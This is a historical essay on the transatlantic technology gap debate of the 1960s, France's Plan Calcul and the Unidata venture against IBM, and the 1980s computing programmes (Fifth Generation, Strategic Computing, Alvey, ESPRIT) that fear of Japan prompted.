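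He thought that Europeans were treating several real changes as one. Growing trade had filled European homes with American goods, though Americans were also buying Volkswagens and flying in Caravelles without much distress. Investment was less balanced. In 1950, European and American companies had owned businesses of about equal value on each other's continents. Since then, European holdings had tripled while American holdings had grown eightfold, making the American holdings between two and three times as large. American scientists, who had won less than a tenth of Nobel prizes in the 1920s, won nearly half in the 1950s, and American employers were hiring away European scientists and engineers. The United States also dominated the alliance militarily. Europeans who feared losing markets could take some reassurance from export figures, but those figures did not show who owned Europe's factories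 or commanded its defence.

### *The American Challenge*

In 1967 the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, who owned and edited the weekly *L'Express*, published *Le Défi américain* (*The American Challenge*), a bestseller that drew on the fear of American ownership. Its first two editions sold out quickly, according to the Spanish diplomat José María de Areilza in *El desafío americano* (1969). Servan-Schreiber warned that in fifteen years the world's third industrial power, after the United States and the Soviet Union, might be American industry in Europe rather than Europe itself.

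He complained that "we pay them to buy us". The United States was spending more abroad than it earned, and the dollars piled up in European banks. American companies borrowed them back and used them to buy European firms, which were cheap because the dollar was overvalued. In 1975, the Spectator's *Catching up* accepted this account as accurate.

Servan-Schreiber admired American methods of organisation and thought Europe should learn from them rather than keep the Americans out. He called for large European companies, joint projects in advanced technology, far more education, and a European authority with enough power to run a common industrial policy. Few governments were ready to give up that much control. One speaker at a Paris conference in January 1968 called the technology gap Europe's "most fashionable" complaint and added that nobody was willing to do anything about it (IAI, 1968).

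That was a fair criticism of the plans for Europe as a whole, but it was too harsh on national governments. France had begun its Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a computer industry, in 1966, and the Netherlands had raised its research budget by 45 per cent in two years.

### How the OECD measured the gap

The OECD could compare countries' research and development because its Frascati Manual of 1962 had given national statisticians a common method for surveying it. Godin describes how governments could then express their research spending as a share of national income and set targets for it. But spending measures only what a country puts into research, and a country that spends twice as much as its neighbour may be no more inventive if it wastes half the money.

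For its *Gaps in Technology* reports, published between 1968 and 1970, the OECD therefore also looked at results. It compared its members in education, research, innovation and trade, and studied industries including computers, electronic components, pharmaceuticals and plastics. It listed important innovations since the war and the country that introduced each one. It also counted patents taken out abroad, payments for patents and licences, and exports of goods that depended heavily on research. In *The emergence of S&T indicators*, Godin (2003) writes that these were the first worldwide indicators of science and technology, and that the debate about the gap gave the OECD its opportunity to develop them.

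None of the measures was neutral. Inhaber and Lipsett later objected that the OECD had no criteria for deciding which innovations to list. If the compilers chose innovations they had heard of, countries with famous companies would look more inventive. Licence payments are also an imperfect measure because they include money that a European subsidiary sends to its American parent company. Combining several indicators guards against the faults of any one of them, unless most of them favour the same country. According to *Making and Remaking the Measurement of Science and Technology*, the measurement of such gaps made little progress over the next forty years.

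The OECD concluded that Europe had enough scientific ability, but that American firms were better at turning discoveries into products and selling them. The reasons had more to do with markets, management and education than with research alone. The examples in Time's essay illustrate all three.

The American market was more than six times as large as that of any single European country, so American companies could spread development costs over more buyers. RCA spent $130 million on colour television before it became profitable. That would be about $22 a set if divided among six million buyers, but $130 if divided among one million. A European firm with an equally good design would therefore have to charge much more or lose money, unless it could sell across borders. Different tax and company laws and incompatible television standards made that difficult. Hendrik Casimir, the research director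 of the Dutch company Philips, suggested that if Americans really wanted to help Europe, they should give each of their fifty states its own currency and put up borders between them.

As for management, Britain had built the world's first nuclear power stations but had recently sold only two abroad, while the American firms General Electric and Westinghouse had sold fifteen. European education was excellent, but only for a small elite. Only 8 per cent of Germans of the usual age entered university, compared with nearly 40 per cent of Americans. Such a system could produce outstanding physicists but too few engineers and managers to exploit their work.

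Science ministers from the OECD countries endorsed the studies in March 1968. The American official Herman Pollack, in *Information Memorandum From the Acting Director*, was pleased to report that the ministers had turned away from a "blame the U.S." philosophy and agreed that Europe had to make the main effort. Washington had hoped for this result; more than a year earlier, the State Department had written that the study might remove the "mystique" of the gap and show that much of the solution depended on Europe.

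American support doesn't make the findings wrong, and Nelson reached similar ones in work for two private foundations. But the findings drew attention away from things the United States could have changed. The Hornig committee had suggested looking at a Pentagon rule that treated foreign bids as 50 per cent more expensive than they were. Pollack advised against changing it for the time being because the United States was short of foreign currency. European firms that needed a bigger market for advanced products therefore remained at a disadvantage in selling to one of the world's largest buyers.

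### The case against copying America

Many Europeans believed American industry owed its lead to military and space contracts and to the size of its companies. If so, Europe needed big public programmes and national champions, meaning domestic firms that a government builds up through money, mergers and orders so that they can match foreign rivals. Nelson thought both explanations were largely mistaken.

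The American lead in civilian industry began long before the contracts. Nelson accepted that the contracts had helped aircraft and computer makers, though less directly than people assumed. In other industries he found few clear cases of military research leading to civilian products. Companies had put only a very small share of the resulting patents to commercial use, and executives whose firms worked in both markets generally did not report striking benefits. Military research could even hold back civilian industry by taking its engineers. The American official J. Herbert Hollomon calculated that only about 120,000 of the roughly 350,000 people doing research and development in industry worked on civilian projects that industry itself paid for. On this reasoning, a European government that copied the American space programme to catch up in civilian industry might fall further behind.

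Nelson also doubted that Europe needed very large firms in every industry. Only such firms could develop missiles or big airliners, but in electronics small and medium-sized companies were still an important source of new technology. Some Americans blamed the loss of their lead in steel on the comfortable position of a few large producers. Nelson attributed American success mainly to competition, mass education and a large market, and he warned that once a government picks a champion, it can no longer be indifferent to whether that firm fails.

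He thought that close cooperation between a government and a group of firms could work very well for adopting technology already in use elsewhere, and could also advance a single, well-defined technology if cost hardly mattered. But he doubted that such cooperation would make a whole economy inventive.

Other American sceptics were more concerned with choosing the right projects. *Europe's Enigmatic Gap* (Kramish, 1967) argued that no European country could match American research spending, and that joint European projects tended to fall apart as they neared the market. Kramish preferred technologies that would quickly benefit the economy and society.

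After the conference in Turin, Nelson added a section to his paper conceding that such arguments were unlikely to persuade Europeans, even with much better evidence, because many of them cared more about autonomy than growth. The Hornig committee heard the same concern. It reported that some Europeans feared that decisions about their industry, "and even their national independence, may not be in their hands", a passage the State Department quotes in its official history. The Caravelle affair gave them good reason to worry, since rapid growth and a trade surplus would not have helped France sell that aircraft to China.

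### Why the alarm faded

Concern about the gap had faded by the middle of 1968. Philip Trezise, the American ambassador to the OECD, wrote in *Airgram From the Mission to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development* that the subject no longer aroused the strong emotions of a year before. He advised against publishing even an edited version of the Hornig report, in case it started the argument again. The State Department's history dates the change too early when it describes concern as largely gone by December 1967. Wilson had made the gap the subject of a major speech only a month before, and Servan-Schreiber's book was still gaining readers.

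Trezise and Pollack both gave much of the credit to American diplomacy, which they had helped to conduct. The OECD studies probably did calm officials, but larger events did more to change the public mood. The Vietnam War and Watergate made the United States look less like a model or an unstoppable rival. The dollar's falls in 1971 and 1973 made European companies more expensive for Americans to buy. American industry had become anxious too. The Aerospace Industries Association's *International R&D Trends* (1972) warned of "strong challenges" to the country's technological leadership, and by the end of the decade books such as *America's Technology Slip* had appeared.

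In *Technological Exchange Between the United States and Europe*, DeBrichambaut (1974) still considered the technology gap real, though hard to measure or even define, but no longer thought it threatened the balance of the world economy. Technology now crossed the Atlantic in both directions. Multinational companies had seemed to cause the gap when almost all of them were American, but they had also become major exporters of technology.

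### Which predictions came true?

In 1967 the West German finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, said that Europe was falling further behind the superpowers every year. But European productivity gained on American productivity for almost three decades. By 1995 an hour of work in France produced as much as an hour in the United States, and de Gaulle's fear of a relatively underdeveloped France had not come true. France then fell behind again, and by 2019 its output per hour was roughly 18 per cent below the American level. Output per hour is an imperfect measure of technology, but this gap began to open when information technology sped up American growth, so Europeans in the 1960s were right to single out computers as important.

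When Servan-Schreiber's fifteen years ended in 1982, American firms were still large employers in Europe but had not taken over its industry, and European companies were investing heavily in the United States. His warning might have helped prevent what he feared, but the fall of the dollar and the recovery of European firms are simpler explanations.

Europeans had also feared permanent second-class status in computing, aerospace and atomic energy. They were largely right about computing but wrong about large airliners. In atomic energy, France gave up its own reactor design at the end of the 1960s and built most of its nuclear power stations under licence from Westinghouse. These stations came to generate most of the country's electricity, and France gradually made the technology its own. Nelson had recommended following the leader cheaply in this way.

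The fear of losing autonomy proved the best founded. In June 1982 the United States forbade European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany supported their firms in fulfilling the contracts, and Washington lifted the ban in November. American control over technology could still disrupt European trade, as it had with the Caravelle, but European governments could resist it when they acted together.

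## What did the attempt to build European rivals to IBM achieve?

Two events in the mid-1960s convinced President de Gaulle's government that France could not rely on the United States for computers. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought half of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker. The US government then refused to let France's atomic energy authority, the CEA, import the most powerful American machines. In July 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul to bring computer-making under French control. Britain and West Germany also supported domestic firms against IBM. In 1973 a French, a German and a Dutch company formed a partnership called Unidata, which broke up within three years.

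American companies did have a large lead in computers. *High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz, 1992), a study of European cooperation in technology, cites the OECD's finding that IBM had about 75 per cent of all installed computers in the West by value. Seven other American companies brought the American share to 90 per cent. The OECD's figures for 1967 also show that the position varied by country.

| Country | Maker | Share of installed computers by number | Share by value |
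|---|---|---|---|
| France | IBM | 43% | 63% |
| France | Bull-General Electric | 31% | 20% |
| West Germany | IBM | 55% | 68% |
| West Germany | Siemens | 4% | 9% |
| Britain | IBM | 29% | 39% |
| Britain | Firms that became ICL in 1968 | 42% | 45% |

IBM's share was higher by value than by number because it sold more of the large machines. In France, its average computer was worth more than twice as much as Bull's. Domestic makers were still ahead only in Britain.

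### The sale of Bull and the export refusal

Bull had run short of money, partly because it rented out its machines and had to wait years to recover the cost of building them. The French government at first turned General Electric away and looked for French investors, but they could not put in enough money, and the government gave in and allowed the sale, which upset de Gaulle. The new management then dropped two of Bull's own machines, and officials began to worry about lay-offs and whether Bull would go on doing research.

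Washington refused the export to stop other countries from building independent nuclear forces, and commerce had little to do with the decision. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), the White House told officials to withhold any help, including equipment sales, that would advance French nuclear weapons by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". The CEA was working on a hydrogen bomb and wanted the new giant computers that the American companies IBM and Control Data had announced in 1964.

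The order left room for argument. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* shows that Rusk was still undecided in late 1964 about two computer sales to France. He had to judge whether blocking them would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. In the letter he also urged the White House to let France have 63 kilograms of enriched uranium, because the United States had promised such deliveries in 1959 and the amount would make little difference.

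Historians disagree about when Washington issued its final refusal. Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a set of slides on the history of large computers, gives May 1965, while other accounts give May 1966. The date bears on what caused the Plan Calcul. Laureen Kuo's *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, cites official French papers from June and December 1965 on developing a computer industry. A refusal in May 1965 may have prompted those papers, whereas one in May 1966 can only have hastened planning that was already well advanced. Bull's sale came before the papers in either case.

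The plan was poorly matched to the second shock. According to Inria, the plan's main goal was a range of medium-sized business computers, and its proposal for a large machine, the P4, remained very vague. The focus on business computers made commercial sense, since far more customers wanted a machine for payrolls and accounts than one for simulating explosions, though a medium-sized business computer would have been of little use to the CEA's bomb designers. Nelson had accepted that a country might sensibly pay extra to be able to do without a foreign supplier, but the French were paying to be able to replace computers that Washington was willing to sell them.

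### How the Plan Calcul worked

De Gaulle and a small group of ministers approved the programme on 19 July 1966. They put it under a delegate for information technology who answered directly to the prime minister. Robert Galley, who had come from the CEA, took the post.

The government arranged a merger between two small firms, the Société d'Electronique et d'Automatique and the Compagnie Européenne d'Automatisme Electronique, to form a national champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). It left out Bull, which was larger than either but half American. Some officials evidently felt this needed defending, because the title of a note Kuo cites asks why the state had not put Bull-General Electric in charge. CII was meant to reduce dependence on American technology, but its first large computer, the 10070, was designed by the American company Scientific Data Systems.

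The plan also paid for a research institute, now called Inria. The plan's first budget was 450 million francs ($90 million) for 1967 to 1970, with about a fifth set aside for electronic components, but the government spent about 640 million francs.

Kuo argues that French officials wanted to avoid an "arsenal system", common in weapons production, in which the state pays for a product, directs its manufacture and buys the result. They wanted CII to become a normal industrial company. Instead the state funded CII, acted as its entrepreneur and bought its products, and Kuo concludes that the Plan Calcul was reduced to the kind of programme officials had hoped to avoid.

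A government that has paid for a new computer can easily become its customer too, because it wants the machine to sell and its own ministries are the easiest buyers to persuade. By 1968 Galley's office was handling the choice of computers for the Ministry of Equipment and for air traffic control. Such orders kept CII in business but gave it less reason to build what a bank or a car maker would have chosen. Nelson acknowledged that American military orders had helped computer makers too, but several American firms competed for those orders and could also sell to a far larger private market.

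### Britain and West Germany

Harold Wilson's government first gave £5 million in grants to the computer maker ICT. In 1968 it arranged a merger between ICT and English Electric's computer business to create a single British company that could compete with IBM. The government took a 10.5 per cent stake in the new company, International Computers Limited (ICL).

The merger left ICL with two ranges of large computers that could not run each other's programs, one of which was compatible with IBM's. ICL decided to keep selling both while it developed a third range, the 2900 series, which was compatible with neither. Customers had to adapt their software to move to the new series, so they had less reason to stay with ICL, and many switched to IBM. ICL's best-selling machines were small ones that were essentially successors to ICT's old range.

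Government orders did much to protect ICL. In its first year it received 94 per cent of central government orders for computers. IBM's share of those orders fell from 32 per cent in 1966 to 13 per cent in 1968, and its share of orders from public corporations fell from 30 per cent to 2 per cent. Public bodies provided 40 per cent of ICL's business in the 1960s, but by 1977 the government provided only 7 per cent, largely because ICL had moved into smaller machines. By this measure, ICL came closer than CII to being the normal company that French officials had wanted.

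West Germany already had a champion in Siemens, its largest electronics company. Sandholtz cites an estimate that Siemens received $1.3 billion of the $1.4 billion the government spent on computer and semiconductor research in the late 1970s. That is hard to reconcile with other figures he gives, which put Siemens's share of semiconductor support at only 25 to 30 per cent, but Siemens was clearly the main beneficiary.

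| Country | First programme | Second programme | Third programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 640 million francs (1967–70) | 1,030 million francs (1971–75) | 1,438 million francs (1976–80) |
| West Germany | 387 million marks (1967–70) | 2,410 million marks (1971–75) | 1,580 million marks (1976–79) |
| Britain, research grants to ICL | £13.5 million (1968–72) | £40 million (1972–76) | |

The first French and German budgets were about equal at the exchange rates of the time. In the early 1970s West Germany spent roughly four times as much as France, although about half of the German money went to universities and research institutes. Britain spent far less on direct grants. ICL was supposed to repay the £40 million once its pre-tax profits reached 7.5 per cent of revenue, which never happened.

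### Why Unidata failed

European makers had tried to work together before. The Irish Times' *Seeing beyond Europe* reports that in 1969 Eurodata, a group made up of ICL, CII, Telefunken and Olivetti, tried and failed to displace IBM as a supplier to the European Space Research Organisation. It also attributes the collapse of merger talks with the German company Nixdorf in the 1970s to ICL's intransigence. In Resurrection, a journal of computing history, a former ICL executive instead describes the firm's many attempts to find European partners, and the editors add that it certainly did not fail for lack of trying.

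Unidata came about because RCA, an American company, left the computer business in 1971. Siemens had been building its large computers under licence from RCA and needed a new source of technology, which CII offered to provide. Philips asked to join in early 1972, and the three companies announced their partnership in July 1973. The press called it "Europe's answer to the American challenge" (Hilger, 2008, *The European Enterprise as a "Fortress"*).

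Ｐhilips, Siemens and CII planned a family of computers that could all run the same software, so customers could move to a bigger machine without rewriting their programs. IBM had pioneered this idea. Philips was to make the two smallest models and CII the two largest, while Siemens and CII were to share the middle of the range. Together the three companies had only 9 per cent of the European computer market. By 1975 Siemens and Philips were selling their machines, but CII was behind schedule. Committees drawn from the three companies ran the project slowly and coordinated it poorly. The partners decided they needed a joint headquarters in Brussels.

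CII had to ask the French government to support the new headquarters, which reopened an argument about the whole policy. General Electric had sold its computer business to the American company Honeywell in 1970, and Bull had become Honeywell Bull. Some officials wanted CII to merge with Honeywell Bull and bring France's old computer maker back under French control. Others wanted CII to stay in Unidata and perhaps buy Honeywell Bull later. The second group had more influence until Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president in 1974. In May 1975 his government announced the merger.

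Siemens and Philips no longer wanted CII as a partner, because its merger with Honeywell Bull would have brought an American company into Unidata, an alliance meant to compete with American companies. Philips then decided to leave, and the partners dissolved Unidata in December 1975. CII and Honeywell Bull completed their merger in 1976.

The French side held the majority in the merged company, CII-Honeywell Bull. Time magazine misleadingly described the deal as an American takeover, and called the Plan Calcul a chimera that France had finally stopped chasing. In *Checkup Time III*, a column in the German computing press, Grosch described CII as the buyer and attributed its change of course to the world slump, the fading of Gaullism and Siemens's dominance within Unidata. The last of these reasons suggests that the French feared dependence on other Europeans as well as on Americans.

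Sandholtz argues more generally that governments accept the loss of control that cooperation requires only after concluding that national policies have failed. In 1975 none of the three big countries had reached that point in computing. The European Commission met the same reluctance after it proposed a joint data-processing programme in 1976, with a budget of 108 million units of European currency. The member governments took three years to approve it and cut the budget to 25 million. The break-up of Unidata left so much bitterness that companies and officials still brought it up repeatedly in the early 1980s when discussing ESPRIT, a European research programme.

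### The customers who kept buying IBM

The French government could order CII into a merger, but it had much less power over computer users. Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* examines how large French organisations chose their computers between the mid-1960s and mid-1980s. IBM kept a strong position throughout and in some places increased its dominance, even in large parts of the public sector.

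The three largest commercial banks never bought a CII computer. They gave IBM most of their data processing and used Bull's machines for particular tasks. The CEA and the national computing centre of the CNRS, France's main public research organisation, insisted on the most powerful machines available, whoever made them, arguing that French research would otherwise fall behind. Regional universities accepted less powerful machines from the national champion.

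The policy put the heaviest burden on public bodies too weak to refuse it. The air force's senior officers argued that changing the system that handled radar signals would endanger national security, and they kept IBM. The civilian air traffic authorities had to switch to CII's incompatible machines. Changing systems presumably carried some risk for airliners too, so the different outcomes probably reflect the two groups' influence more than any difference in need.

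CII behaved like these customers when it bought parts. The Plan Calcul had also created a semiconductor champion, Sescosem, whose chips CII was supposed to use, but CII bought more advanced American chips. European computer makers generally faced the same choice, because second-rate components would have put them at a further disadvantage against IBM. Protecting each stage of production separately would have made the finished computers worse.

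French users as a group did not lack computing power. Inria counts 148 large computers of all makes in France in 1969, more than in any other country except the United States. Seven were from Control Data's 6000 series, which was at the centre of the export dispute.

### What remained

No European champion displaced IBM, and the 1976 merger did not make the French champion, CII-Honeywell Bull, self-supporting. The company received 1,326 million francs, more than nine-tenths of the third plan's budget, as well as money to cover CII's past losses. The state also guaranteed it 4 billion francs in orders between 1976 and 1980, more than the three plans cost together. The orders were not a pure loss, since the ministries received computers, but the official budgets leave out much of the support. Between 1983 and 1993, according to The Irish Times, Bull received another billion francs a year on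 average.

Margaret Thatcher's government sold the state's last shares in ICL in 1979 but had to guarantee the company's losses in 1981. By the mid-1990s, according to Tech Monitor's review of a history of the industry by Paul Gannon, ICL was barely profitable and controlled by the Japanese company Fujitsu, Philips had left the computer business, and Bull was in financial trouble while the French government prepared to privatise it.

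The Plan Calcul's most durable product was the research institute. In the 1970s a team there under Louis Pouzin built Cyclades, an experimental computer network whose method of sending data in independent packets influenced the designers of the internet. Its switching nodes were Mitra 15 minicomputers, CII's best commercial product. CII and its successors made nearly 8,000 Mitra 15s between 1971 and 1985, mostly for French customers. The programme also gave many engineers experience in designing computers and writing software, though nobody can say how many would have gained that experience elsewhere.

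Competition helped some parts of the industry more than choosing a champion did. Mounier-Kuhn finds in *Les périphériques, un objet central* that SPERAC, the plan's equivalent of a champion in peripherals such as printers and disk drives, did not last long, while open tenders and a variety of suppliers preserved competition.

*French National Paths Within a Global Computing Market* takes a more favourable view of state intervention. It follows French policy into the early 1990s, including original projects such as Minitel, the telephone authority's online service, and argues that France lost projects and a long-term strategy when the state withdrew. This is a fair defence of ambitious public projects in computing but a weaker defence of CII, because the telephone authority could build Minitel without a French rival to IBM.

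### France without the Plan Calcul

If the government had done nothing, French companies and laboratories would probably have bought much the same mixture of IBM, Bull and Control Data machines. The two firms that became CII were small, and they would most likely have found a foreign owner, closed, or kept to military and industrial equipment. France could have founded the research institute without a national champion, so the institute's achievements do little to justify the money that went to CII.

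Nixdorf comes closest to showing what a European firm could do without government support. Founded in the 1950s, it avoided state aid and made small computers for businesses, a market in which IBM was less dominant. By the early 1980s it had 10.5 per cent of the European market for these systems, and it made more than half its sales outside Germany, including a fifth in the United States. But it suffered heavy losses at the end of the 1980s, and Siemens took it over in 1990.

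The record of American firms also makes it unlikely that better management of CII would have changed the outcome. General Electric and RCA were far richer than any French computer maker and sold in the world's largest market, yet both had given up competing with IBM by the end of 1971.

The attempt achieved only partial autonomy, the aim that mattered most to de Gaulle. The French state recovered control of Bull, though at a high and continuing price. But nearly ten years after the Plan Calcul began, France's nuclear weapons designers still depended on American computers and needed an American president's permission to buy the one they wanted. When they ordered a Control Data 7600 in 1975, IBM protested because Washington had repeatedly told it that such sales were forbidden. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Secretary of State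 Henry Kissinger that the 1964 order still blocked the sale. They proposed approving one advanced computer and letting the French choose the maker. Kissinger at first rejected the proposal, but in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* he later recommended an exception, provided that talks with Giscard went well during his state visit.

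## How did fear of Japan set off a computing race in the 1980s?

By the early 1980s Europeans worried about Japan's computer industry as well as America's. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and in October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers with artificial intelligence. Many foreigners credited MITI with Japan's rapid postwar growth, so they took its plans seriously. By early 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes of their own.

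### A computer that reasons

Most computers of the time carried out one instruction after another, in an order set by a programmer. MITI wanted a machine whose basic operation was logical inference, so that it would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. Suppose a computer stores the facts that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Yumi's grandparents, the computer can find Aiko even though no programmer has written out the steps. Computer scientists call this approach logic programming.

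With thousands of facts and rules, the number of possible chains of reasoning grows very quickly. The Japanese planners therefore wanted many processors to follow different chains at the same time, a technique called parallel processing. ICOT was the research institute that ran the project from April 1982. Its *Aim of the Project* gives the project's purpose as combining parallel processing with reasoning from facts and rules. The planners hoped that such machines would eventually converse with their users.

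The Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected companies to add at least as much, according to Creative Computing (1984). The final investment was 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff consisted of around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

### How a research project became a threat

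While planning the project, MITI had consulted Western researchers, including the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. He was a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that imitate the judgement of specialists such as doctors or chemists. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Feigenbaum praised the project in a 1981 speech in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

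In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more valuable than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to try to dominate the knowledge industry. They warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". In *Computers that think in Japanese?*, the reviewer Neil Birss called the book "a call to arms". The British computer maker Clive Sinclair recommended it to anyone concerned with computers in Britain.

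The project was basic research, and MITI had no plans to sell products from it. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum began warning of a Japanese threat because American funders had stopped believing AI researchers' promises and had cut their grants in the 1970s. His field stood to gain from fear of Japan, much as the US Air Force had gained from fear of a missile gap, but he may well have believed his own warnings. Joseph Weizenbaum, another AI scientist, pointed out in 1983 that leading American researchers had said 25 years earlier that they were close to achieving what the Japanese now hoped to do.

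### The American response

The Strategic Computing Initiative was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed it in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese were presenting their plans. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), treats the timing as a coincidence. Kahn thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and needed more money.

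The official reasons for the programme kept changing. In a draft of September 1982, Kahn justified the cost by competition with Japan, which he feared would overtake the United States in AI as it had in memory chips. In his draft of May 1983, he cited the Soviet Union instead. The summary of *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan DARPA published that October, did not mention Japan and was mainly about the battlefield. One example was a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. When four aircraft approached together and then flew off in different directions, the radar lost all of them, and engineers needed several days to correct its program. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises by themselves.

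In Congress, however, the threat from Japan was the persuasive argument. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of a House committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to it. Battista recommended giving Cooper substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had returned from a visit to Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and were taking the wrong approach, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

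Fear of Japan therefore helped the programme get funding more than it shaped its contents, which Kahn had largely chosen for other reasons. It affected American industry more directly. In early 1982 the head of Control Data called a meeting of 18 industry leaders, partly in response to warnings about Japan. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), through which rival companies jointly funded research. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages that companies in such ventures could face under competition law.

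### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain's Alvey programme began in June 1983. It was named after John Alvey, the head of research at British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it in 1982. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asks why Margaret Thatcher's government adopted it. Her ministers wanted the state to withdraw from industry, favoured competition and opposed picking winners, yet they paid rival firms to work together on a few chosen technologies. Alarm about Japan was part of the reason. But Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, also reports that quarrels between government departments, and between university and industrial researchers, had held up a British programme until Alvey's committee settled them.

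The European Community's programme was ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, which member governments adopted on 28 February 1984. *Project START*, an article in an American computing journal, describes MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT as responses to "Japan's challenge". The size of the American programme is unlikely to have inspired ESPRIT, although Garvey writes that it did, because the European Commission proposed ESPRIT in 1982, more than a year before DARPA published its plan. The Commission had been working on a policy for information technology since at least 1980, before the Tokyo announcement. Japan's project probably made governments readier to accept something that the Commission already wanted.

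| Programme | Start | Planned budget | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | April 1982 | About $450 million of public money over ten years | Computers that reason from stored knowledge |
| Alvey (Britain) | June 1983 | £350 million over five years | Advanced information technology |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | October 1983 | About $600 million of public money over five years | Machine intelligence, first of all for defence |
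| ESPRIT (European Community) | February 1984 | 1.5 billion ecus over five years, half from industry | A more competitive European industry |

These plans gave the Fifth Generation project about $45 million of public money a year. Strategic Computing was to get about $120 million a year, and ESPRIT received roughly the same at 1984 exchange rates, so from the start Western governments were outspending the Japanese project they feared.

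### Sharing research instead of backing a champion

Alvey and ESPRIT helped pay for research that several companies and universities carried out together, before there was anything to sell, whereas the Plan Calcul had backed a single company. ESPRIT's projects also included partners from different countries, and the Community paid half their costs.

An invented example shows the appeal of shared research. Three companies each need a new method of designing chips, which costs 30 million to develop. If they work separately, they spend 90 million in total. If they share one project and the government pays half, each company spends 5 million, and all three can use the method in competing products. The government does not have to promise orders or rescue anyone, and if the research fails, its loss is limited to 15 million.

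Under this arrangement, the partners also depended on one another less than Unidata's members, who had been building a single range of computers together. A company that left an ESPRIT project damaged only that project.

ESPRIT and Alvey mostly subsidised research, which Europeans already did well. Companies still had to turn that research into products by themselves, even though the OECD had found in the 1960s that Europeans were weak at this.

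Governments had not entirely given up their national champions either. Large firms led almost every Alvey project, according to The Economist's *Europe's Technology Gap* (1984). West Germany had its own five-year, 3-billion-mark electronics programme and had just given a tenth of that money to Siemens for a single joint development with Philips. The Economist thought public support for electronics research was sensible in principle but accused governments of "repeating the same old European mistakes".

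### The second technology gap debate

The same article, published in November 1984, said the idea of a European technology gap deserved "a very cold eye", partly because nobody could define high technology. One definition by American officials included soap and cement. Europe was also doing well in several advanced industries. Its nuclear power industry was healthier than America's, Airbus was winning some American orders, and the Ariane rocket was taking customers from the space shuttle. Western Europe had about 30 per cent of the world market for medicines and 27 per cent of the market for telecommunications equipment, more than its share of the world economy.

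In electronics, however, Europe's share of world semiconductor production had fallen in ten years from 14.5 to 9.5 per cent. The Economist was more worried that Europe's share of world chip consumption had fallen from 30 to 19 per cent, because this meant that European manufacturers were slow to put electronics into cars, machines and other goods. The Community's trade deficit in electronics had passed $9 billion in 1983, even though a very strong dollar should have helped European exporters.

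The Economist blamed this on too much stability. Of Europe's ten largest semiconductor firms in 1957, eight were still in the top ten in 1982, compared with one or two in the United States. In West Germany and France, only 1.2 per cent of manufacturing firms closed in a year, against more than 3.5 per cent in the United States and Japan. Europe was also still divided into separate markets. Its companies had spent more than $10 billion, over eight times the whole budget of ESPRIT, developing ten different digital telephone exchanges, while Japanese companies had spent no more than $2 billion on two.

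The magazine's advice was close to what Richard Nelson had said in 1967. It urged Europe to stop trying to catch up in existing technologies, license them from the Americans and Japanese, and use what it learned to compete in the next generation of technology. It also recommended that European countries open their markets to one another and make it easier to start, close and leave a company. European firms later prospered in mobile telephones, where a common standard called GSM gave them a large market. But it is hard to know how much weight to give the figures on company closures, because Japan's large firms were famously stable and the country was doing well in electronics at the time.

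### What the evaluators found

An independent Review Board examined ESPRIT after only two years, too early to judge whether its work would sell. The board found that ESPRIT was progressing faster than expected and had started cooperation across Europe, especially among small and medium-sized companies. A later Council decision, available on EU Monitor, summarises these conclusions, which the member governments noted in April 1986.

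The Court of Auditors, which checks how the Community spends its money, looked at competitiveness and was much more critical. According to Tech Monitor, the court credited ESPRIT with some remarkable successes but found it too slow in designing and carrying out projects. Such delays could make even good research worthless, because the industry's products were often obsolete within a few years. The court also found that many projects gave too little thought to whether anyone could sell the results.

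A second Review Board assessed ESPRIT and two other Community programmes, and the Commission replied with a promise that demand would play a larger part in its future research (CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*). A later panel that assessed all Community research still wanted programme managers to be clearly responsible for getting results into use (CORDIS's *The "Davignon" Report*). The report is named after Etienne Davignon, who was industry commissioner when ESPRIT began.

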